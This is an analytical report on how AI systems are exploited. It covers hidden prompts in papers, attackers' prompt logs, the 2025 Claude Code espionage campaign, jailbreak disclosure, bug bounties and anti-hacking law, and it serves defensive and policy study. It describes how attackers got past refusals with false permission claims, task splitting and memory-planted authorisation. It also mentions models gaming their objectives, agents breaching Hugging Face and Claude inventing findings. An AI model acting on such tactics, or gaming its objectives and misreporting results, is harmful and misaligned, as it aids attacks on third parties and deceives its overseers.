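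Conferences have also used hidden text to catch reviewers who break rules against using AI. In 2026, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in every paper that told any AI model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each one, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. Reviewers can easily evade the method once they know about it, so it probably caught only the careless ones.

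Using hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews also damages trust. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did the same later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the rejection after finding a hidden instruction in a second paper too.

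Features that are hard to fake avoid some of these problems. If the employer supervised its test more closely, so that each faked point cost 10 instead of 2, nobody would fake more than two points. With a pass mark of 50, applicants with true scores of 48 or above could then pass, and an applicant with a true score of 55 would not need to fake any points. That is better for qualified applicants than a mark of 60, but somebody has to pay for the supervision. Features that are hard to fake can also burden honest people, for example if the employer asks for a certificate that takes months to earn.

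Appeal to a human reviewer helps people whom a rule misjudges, such as the applicant with the odd template. A person reading the printed page also won't see white text. But reviewing takes time, which the institution usually wanted to save, and reviewers with too many cases tend to confirm the system's decisions. If an appeal explains the decision, later applicants can also learn what to fake. AAAI-26 avoided part of the problem by having its AI reviewer comment on papers without scoring them, so there was no AI score to inflate and people still made the decision.

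### When gaming is resistance to a bad rule

Some gaming corrects a rule's mistakes. When the employer raises its mark to 60, an applicant with a true score of 55 is still good enough for the job, and gets the decision they deserve by faking five points. Miller and colleagues cite Burrell and others, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to have some control over decisions about them, whether or not it improves anything. Rules can also push people into choices that harm them. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a tool that estimates the risk of child abuse partly from a family's use of public services, so parents may avoid food aid or public housing for fear of a high score.

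Authors who hid instructions in papers have made a similar case, arguing that reviewers who use AI are often breaking the rules themselves and that the instructions don't affect anyone who reads the paper properly. The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* reports that Gelman, a critic of bad research practice, found the authors' reaction understandable. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes a conference that rejected a paper for scientific misconduct, although its policies didn't explicitly forbid hidden prompts.

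ICML's organisers answered this argument in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer shouldn't take it. Lin adds that an author who only wanted to expose lazy reviewers could have planted a harmless instruction, such as one to review a different paper, but all the instructions Lin found favoured the author. ICLR, another AI conference, now classes hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

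The reply is convincing for hidden prompts, because a conference has limited places, and accepting one paper on a false review may mean rejecting a better one. It is weaker where the rule is unjust and people have no other way to challenge it. A family that fears a risk score can't easily get the formula changed. A lower score doesn't take a place from anyone else, although a child in real danger could lose protection. The expense company's staff have less of an excuse, because they can ask for a higher limit if €100 is too low for a team dinner. Splitting the bill hides the problem from the manager who could fix it.

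## Who exploits AI systems and why

An employee, a hired tester and a spy can all type the same jailbreak into the same chatbot. They differ in what they want from it, what else they can reach, and who suffers if it works:

| Who | Usual access | Typical skill | Motive | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | An ordinary account | Little | Fun, or seeing what happens | Usually nobody |
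| Hobbyist jailbreakers | Ordinary accounts and downloaded models | Mixed, since many copy shared prompts | The challenge, or uncensored answers | The provider, and anyone the output targets |
| Paid testers and academics | Accounts, sometimes with extra access from the provider | High | Pay, publication, safer systems | Nobody, if the test stays within its limits |
| Criminals | Stolen keys, ordinary accounts, planted text | Novice to expert | Money | Account holders, and the people they rob |
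| States | Accounts, plus their own staff and tools | High | Intelligence, or control of critics | Governments, companies, dissidents |
| Rivals | Many accounts, often through resellers | High | A cheaper way to build a model | The provider |
| People subject to a decision | The form, CV or paper that the system reads | Little | A better decision | The institution and honest competitors |

The hobbyists' motives in this table are partly a guess from what they share. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) cites earlier research on jailbreaks from Reddit and Discord, many of which use personas or invented stories. Rivals are unusual because ordinary users may never notice what they do. Google (2026) describes copying its Gemini models through their answers as effectively intellectual property theft.

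People also move between the rows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A group can also span several rows, as Storm-2139 did by including toolmakers, suppliers and users. Academics who test a system without permission may look like criminals to its provider and may take a legal risk.

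### Why a system that games its objective doesn't fit

An AI system that games its own objective has the access its provider gave it, plus anything it can break into. Its skill comes from the same training that led it to exploit the score. Its motive is the hardest to identify. A thief has a use for the money, but an expense assistant that approves every claim gains nothing by doing so, and its training explains the behaviour without assuming that it wants anything.

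Prosecution and closed accounts can deter people who exploit AI systems, but they don't deter a model that games its own score. The provider can, however, change how the model is scored and retrain it, which isn't possible with a person.

Studies of misuse often leave such cases out. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as deliberate use by individuals and organisations, or an attack on an AI system, and excludes harm from a malfunction with no discernible actor. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security researchers at Cisco Talos wrote that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". That is a reasonable warning about what criminals could do with the same abilities, but the agents breached Hugging Face's systems regardless of whether anyone intended harm.

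### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save a record on the user's computer of what the user types. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) analyses attackers' records. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

Talos found that attackers usually just told the model they had permission, and it found no elaborate disguises or codes. Many attackers said they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty programme. Some divided the work among several sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One wrote a claim of blanket permission into the assistant's long-term memory, where it applied to every later conversation.

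One operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model's first response described the plan as close to phishing, because the messages implied that the recipients had accounts with the sender. The operator then claimed, without giving evidence, that the recipients were former members of an old website. The model treated the claim as true, dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere.

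In another case, someone asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built the basic tool, then began to object as signs of an attack accumulated, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions that the person seemed to control.

These records show what attackers typed, which investigators usually have to infer. But Talos describes its collection only as "a significant corpus", without giving the number of logs or attackers. The email case rests on five sessions, and the case of a Brazilian security tester rests on 64. A case of large-scale credential theft includes no conversations, only instruction files, tools and output. In a cryptocurrency-mining case, the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining software.

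The sample is also limited to people careless enough to leave their files exposed. More careful attackers may use better disguises, or may not need them because they run models without refusals on their own machines. Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, but several of its cases include refusals. Models responded with requests for written authorisation, and refused to build a page for stealing passwords or run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) against a live website. The logs show that lying often works without much effort, but its success rate can't be calculated without a count of requests and refusals.

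It is also hard to tell from the logs who was lying. The Brazilian tester kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report in a security company's name, which suggests paid work. But the tester also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords in one attack. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who look for flaws for a living.

Some harmful requests succeed without any false claim. Hussain gave ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance and got substantive guidance for 33 of them. A curious user or a stalker could have got that guidance just by asking. In a separate set of 55 jailbreak prompts, 40 succeeded, but the two sets contained different requests, so comparing them doesn't show how much jailbreaking adds.

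### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

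The operators connected Claude to common security tools and built software that divided each attack into small tasks. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested an exploit. After a person approved the exploit, Claude used it to enter the network, collected passwords and searched databases. Claude also sorted the stolen data by how valuable it was to the operators, and a person decided what to keep.

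The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests and by giving it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The deception worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests but doesn't explain the calculation, and other measures give very different results. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results, which is about 3 or 4% of the total time. But people made nearly all the decisions that Anthropic considers critical, such as whether to launch an attack and what to take.

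Outside experts doubted both the figure and its importance. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would do what attackers want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. The article also points to the attack's low success rate and the attackers' familiar tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

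Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, who saw the operation as a hybrid, with an AI carrying out tasks under human direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks trivial but worried that an AI had largely coordinated them.

Other critics objected to how little Anthropic disclosed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that the company published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other organisations could use to look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had an interest too, since it published such models. China's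 Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The strongest criticism is the lack of evidence, because outsiders couldn't verify the attribution or the 80 to 90% figure. The low success rate is a weaker criticism. A spy agency may be satisfied with a few breaches among 30 valuable targets if each attempt takes little staff time, and nobody knows how many of those targets a human team would have breached.

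Later evidence supports the general claim better than the exact figure. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. That report comes from the same company, but Google has since reported something similar. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes attack software that exploited already-patched flaws without human input.

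### Whether most misuse is still simple

Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used features available to any user, such as voice cloning or image generation, and needed little technical skill. The most common aim was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). Many of these cases fall outside unintended use as defined here, because cloning a voice with a voice-cloning tool doesn't exploit a weakness in the tool.

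Almost all the attacks on AI systems that Marchal and colleagues found came from research and testing. The two exceptions were a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission, and an uncensored chatbot. All 11 prompt injections and all four jailbreaks in the data came from research.

The reports that followed were similar at first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. Its next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mostly covers scams and covert influence operations.

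By May 2026, criminals had used AI to build a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes this as the first confirmed case. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own errors probably hindered them. In September, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

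The 2024 finding still holds in one respect, since most attackers seem to use widely available models and tell simple lies. But the abilities widely available to them have grown from imitating a voice to carrying out much of a break-in. The count of two attacks on working systems is also badly out of date, given the trade in stolen access keys and the attackers' false claims in Talos's logs. Those claims are jailbreaks whenever the model would have refused without them.

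The 2026 reports disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. Cisco Talos found that skill largely determined the results. Novices built tools that worked but couldn't improve them, while experts built very effective ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that skill was a weak predictor of risk among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

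These findings are compatible because Talos and Anthropic measured different things. Talos looked at what attackers achieved. Anthropic's score combines the threat an attacker poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice who gets dangerous code from a model but can't make it work could score highly with Anthropic and look like a failure to Talos. Attackers with modest skill can still do damage, even when few of their attempts succeed. One operator whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate developer had a list of 9,180 systems and took data from 54 of them, a success rate of 0.6%.

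The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may over-represent attackers who used Claude heavily. Most of the 832 attackers in the sample used it to prepare attacks. About two thirds developed malicious software with it, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

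### What incident data miss

Journalists can report only what they hear about, and they prefer cases that interest readers. A fake video of a politician makes the news more easily than a stolen price list. Relying on news reports can therefore leave out many cases. The 2024 data include only four jailbreaks, although researchers were already collecting jailbreaks from public forums in 2023. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may often happen without publicity and that companies may keep attacks private.

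AI providers have better records, but only of how their own models are used. Anthropic can't see what an attacker does with a rival's model, and no provider can see what happens on an attacker's own computer. Talos describes one attacker who switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, so a provider could have counted the refusal as a successful defence while the attack continued elsewhere.

Many of these sources also come from companies with something to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reports news of autonomous attacks and promotes Google's own defence product. Cisco sells security products too, and Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful. But providers also have a reason not to report misuse, because doing so admits that their safeguards failed for a time. If one provider publishes 20 cases and another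 publishes none, the second may have looked less carefully.

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel examples of misuse it found, not typical ones, so a reader who treats them as a representative sample will overestimate how sophisticated the average attacker is. Evidence can also look stronger than it is when several sources repeat the same account. The 2025 espionage campaign has entries in the AI Incident Database and in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack methods, where it is titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but both entries depend on Anthropic's account.

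A lack of known victims is harder to interpret for attacks demonstrated in laboratories. Criminals may ignore the more difficult ones because simpler methods work well enough, or they may be using some of them undetected, as a fraudster who plants an email could. The lack of known victims is therefore stronger evidence that criminals are not using attacks that leave obvious traces than that they are not using prompt injection.

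Criminals can also adopt attacks first developed by researchers. By September 2026, Anthropic had listed prompt injection against exposed AI gateways and agents among the methods opportunistic criminals use. A company that waits for reports of victims before defending against a published attack may be attacked in the meantime.

Marchal and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports, as American aviation does. Anonymity would make it easier for companies to disclose attacks without damaging their reputations, though the reports would still miss attacks that nobody had noticed.

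## How flaws are reported and repaired

Repairing an AI system can mean removing a flaw, making an attack less likely to work, or limiting the damage when it does work. Each has its own test of success and its own cost to honest users:

| Repair | Example | How to check it | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the flaw | Cancelling a leaked access key | Try the old key | Programs that used the key stop until they get a new one |
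| Making the attack less likely to work | Training a classifier to recognise a jailbreak | Repeat the attack many times, with variations | Answers to some harmless requests |
| Limiting the damage | Stopping a mail agent from sending files to strangers | Assume the attack works and see what it can reach | Some useful actions |

### Three flaws from discovery to repair

Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* cites 28.65 million secrets, such as keys and passwords, that leaked publicly on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Many may be useless to a thief, since Pixee also mentions a set of 20,000 supposed secrets, 90% of which were inert and sat in five code collections. When a working key leaks, its owner can cancel it within minutes of finding out. This prevents further use of the key but doesn't recover the money a thief has already spent.

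Jailbreaks take longer to repair, and if a model runs on its provider's servers, only the provider can repair it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case from report to repair. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

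The new classifier made the jailbreak less likely to work but didn't block it completely. If one attempt in 100 still got through and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and a new variation might get through more often.

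Legitimate users lost access for more than two weeks, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Biologists faced tighter restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

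Flaws that let attackers plant instructions are often repaired with an ordinary software update. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, has a public record of a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. The record lists the affected versions, so a company that runs its own copy can check whether it is affected and install a newer version. When the software runs on the provider's servers, customers have to wait for the provider to fix it. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email make Copilot leak data.

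An update like this closes one route of attack, but the model still can't reliably tell content from commands. An attacker may therefore find another, as researchers did twice with ChatGPT in 2026.

### How the software industry handles flaws

Software companies and researchers have an established routine called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, which gets a limited time, often a few months, to fix it before the details become public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the role of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has accepted reports, passed them to every affected company and helped to agree on a publication date, so that no single company can keep a finding secret.

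A flaw in a product usually also gets a CVE identifier, a unique number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that researchers, software makers and customers can tell they are talking about the same flaw. Separately, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, to judge how urgent a flaw is. Scoring involves judgement, which is why EchoLeak received two different scores.

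AI tools are now straining this routine by finding flaws faster than people can check them. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and invented flaws. Volunteers who maintain free software often have to sort through these. AI also helps with repairs. A speaker from the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no changes from a person.

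The routine for reporting and repairing flaws works well for the software around a model. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in programs that it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, where customers have no fix to install. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other problems with a model's output.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this kind of boundary. It considers whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether an identifier would help users fix that particular model. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because practically every model is open to the same families of attack. A possible exception is a model trained on poisoned data, since users can identify the affected file and stop using it.

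The argument is convincing for adversarial examples, which affect nearly all image classifiers. It is weaker for jailbreaks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so refusing is part of the intended function. A jailbreak may also work on one version of a model and fail on the next, and customers could then use a public number to find out which version to avoid.

### Where the routine breaks down

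In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that machine learning needs its own reporting process. One reason is that a model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, and after an update a tester tries it 20 times without success. If the update had changed nothing, this would still happen 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. The tester needs 29 failures in a row to bring the probability below 5%. For a jailbreak that works once in 100 attempts, the tester needs 299 failures in a row, and the provider may well close the tester's account before then.

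Many models can also share a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. Whoever finds the flaw has to contact each company separately, using a different form each time.

Developers can rarely fix a jailbreak with a single patch. They can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or watch accounts more closely, but each change may leave some version of the attack working. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which is one reason it gives for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view, since Anthropic had a new classifier in under three weeks, although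 the government was waiting.

People also disagree about whether an output is a flaw at all, a dispute that rarely arises over something like a stolen password. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not show a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give real help with something like a biological weapon. In Anthropic's view, the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. Under the usual definition that is a jailbreak, though perhaps a harmless one.

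### Scoring a jailbreak

A severity scale could turn some of these disputes into arguments about degree. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

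- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the total but not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

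Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding suggests that the finding would also rate CJS-0, since every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Yet that finding took Fable 5 offline worldwide. The scale can prevent such a mismatch only if governments accept its starting point. That starting point also means that when one company's model becomes easy to misuse, jailbreaks of other companies' models are rated less severe, even though nobody's safeguards have improved.

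0DIN, a bug bounty programme from Mozilla, uses its *Jailbreak Evaluation* to score jailbreak methods from 0 to 10 and run standard tests on the answers they produce. One test checks for specific technical details about a biological weapon, and an answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. Checking for details is quick and consistent, but it can't easily show whether the instructions would work.

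### What bounties pay and forbid

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. Money for jailbreaks often comes through special contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for methods that work on leading companies' models.

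Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. It isn't clear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

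Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its other programme, but it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other companies about it, and can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the government's order, rather than to a difference in risk.

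Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google offers feedback buttons inside its products, but users cannot describe a jailbreak method through them, and Google does not promise a reply.

Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak for weapons questions still works, but it is harder to justify once the provider has fixed it. A company that grades its own failures in private also has a reason to grade them leniently, because its reputation depends on strong safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Gleave has a stake in the matter because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, but the proposal is close to what software companies already do.

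### Publishing or withholding

Barton-Cooper's experience shows what can happen without a working channel. In October 2025 he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Ten months later he and Gleave published an account of the episode that left out the jailbreak.

Announcing a jailbreak without publishing the details puts pressure on the company without giving attackers the method, but readers can't check how serious the jailbreak was. Full publication would let them check and would help other developers test their models. It would also help criminals more quickly than publishing many software flaws does, because exploiting a software flaw often takes an expert, while anybody can paste a jailbreak into a chat window. Keeping quiet indefinitely is also risky,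 because the flaw stays open and the next person to find it may sell it.

A disclosure deadline of a few months is a sensible compromise for models that the provider runs itself. It makes less sense for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, which will still have the weakness when the deadline passes. But keeping a jailbreak for these models secret offers little protection, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Keeping it secret matters most when the same method also works on a better-defended closed model.

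### One report for many developers

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that researchers would not have to file separate reports. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 questions. Most forms asked for little more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre's team that the name alone is often not enough information, because the same model may behave differently in a chat window, in another company's product or in a different mode.

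The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required questions and up to 30 in total, depending on the answers. Reporters answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. The form classifies the report from these answers, so reporters don't have to decide whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident". A third question identifies reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, and the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities. Everyone else gets a machine-readable file in a standard format and can choose which developers, agencies and databases receive it.

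CERT/CC is among the recipients, and CMU says its experts can issue a CVE identifier when a report warrants one. Some AI flaws could therefore get a public number even when the developer's policy doesn't call for one.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre describe FLARE-AI, a shared channel for reporting flaws, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They released it in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A shared channel is also a tempting target for thieves who want unrepaired flaws, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of the reports itself.

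### Why specification gaming has no such channel

Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep attackers from learning about a flaw before somebody fixes it. When an AI system games its own score, there is no attacker to hide the details from. The developer also sets the score and is often the only one who can see it. If a company's expense assistant approves everything, the company can see the bad decisions but can't easily tell whether a flawed score or an ordinary error caused them.

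People who game a rule know about the flaw, but they benefit from it. The staff who split their dinner bill, for example, have no reason to report the loophole.

FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw covers the assistant's behaviour because it includes any behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy, with or without malicious intent. But a report would help only if the developer investigated how it had trained the model.

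Developers learn about some flaws from other companies' incident reports. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warned other developers about tasks that give an agent no safe way to give up, and they can look for the same fault in their own training. But companies usually publish these reports after harm has occurred, and they decide how much to reveal.

Outsiders can run shared test sets such as *SpecBench* and *CheatBench* on any model they can use and compare the results, even if the company that made the model won't discuss its flaws. FAR.AI built its jailbreak comparison for the same reason. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains, developers had mostly compared each model with their own previous one, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure. A public test can lose its value if developers train on it, and it only detects the kinds of gaming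 that its designers thought of.

### Assuming that the model will misbehave

Developers can't find every flaw or reliably remove the ones they know about, so some security specialists plan for failure. The July working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) recommends that designers treat the model inside an agent as if it were as malicious as possible, then ask what the agent's permissions would let such a model do.

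Rescorla's reason is that a model may fail on a new input even if it passed every test on similar ones. With the worst-case assumption, the designer also doesn't have to predict the cause. A planted instruction, a badly worded request and a dishonest provider can all lead to the same harmful action, and a limit on that action protects against all three.

Suppose the expense company's honest claims never exceed €12,000 a day. It sets its payment server to stop at €15,000 and compares payments with receipts every Friday. The most it can lose between checks, whatever goes wrong with the assistant, is

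daily limit × days between checks = €15,000 × 7 = €105,000

Checking every day would cut that to €15,000 without changing the model. The limit works only if the assistant can't change it, so it has to be in separate software. But after an unusually large company event, some employees will have to wait another day for their money.

Taken literally, the assumption would rule out giving an agent any permissions. Rescorla doesn't go that far, and accepts that the permissions that make an agent dangerous also make it useful. The approach can't prevent harm an agent does within its permissions, as when a hidden instruction gets an AI reviewer to praise a bad paper.

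Permissions also cannot contain the harm from a jailbroken chatbot that only writes text, because the harm happens after the text leaves the system. Rescorla argues that defences have to focus on what people do with the answer, particularly since no provider controls open-weight models. For chemical and biological weapons, that means restricting the ingredients and watching for people who try to buy them.

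## What the law counts as hacking, misuse or negligence

Most anti-hacking laws were written for people who break into computers. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* whether such laws cover people who mislead a machine-learning system without breaking into it. They found that the CFAA could be read either way. A broad reading might criminalize researchers and people who wear make-up to avoid face recognition, while a narrow one might leave companies with little reason to make their systems hard to fool.

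### The tests of access and damage

Two of the Act's offences matter most for AI systems. A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. A person commits the damage offence by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

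Both offences apply to "protected computers", which in practice means almost any device connected to the internet. The most serious cases carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Victims can also sue, though a private company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000.

Using a stolen access key falls easily under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the thief has no permission to use the account and the model's answers are information. Microsoft could therefore readily include the CFAA in its claims against Storm-2139. The Act's damage offence fits less well, because the model keeps working normally while the victim pays for the thief's use.

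An altered road sign is much harder to count as hacking. In one of Calo and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless-car company learns how to deface a stop sign so that driverless cars speed up, then defaces one near a competitor's plant. A car misses the sign and somebody is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted "information" from the sign to the car. Courts have stretched the meaning of that word before when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, it covered a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system.

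The defence would reply that the founder didn't bypass any security, and that a car's camera is supposed to look at signs. In *United States v. Kane*, a man won money from an electronic poker machine by pressing buttons in an order that triggered a software flaw. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to treat him as a hacker, because he hadn't bypassed any security measure.

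*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) supports the defence, arguing that an altered input is unlikely to violate either provision because it makes the system give a wrong answer but destroys no data and disables nothing. This is the better reading of "damage", because the same car will correctly read the next unaltered sign. The founder would still be criminally liable, since defacing a stop sign and endangering drivers are crimes under other laws. Likewise, the employee who alters an €18 receipt commits ordinary fraud whether or not the CFAA applies.

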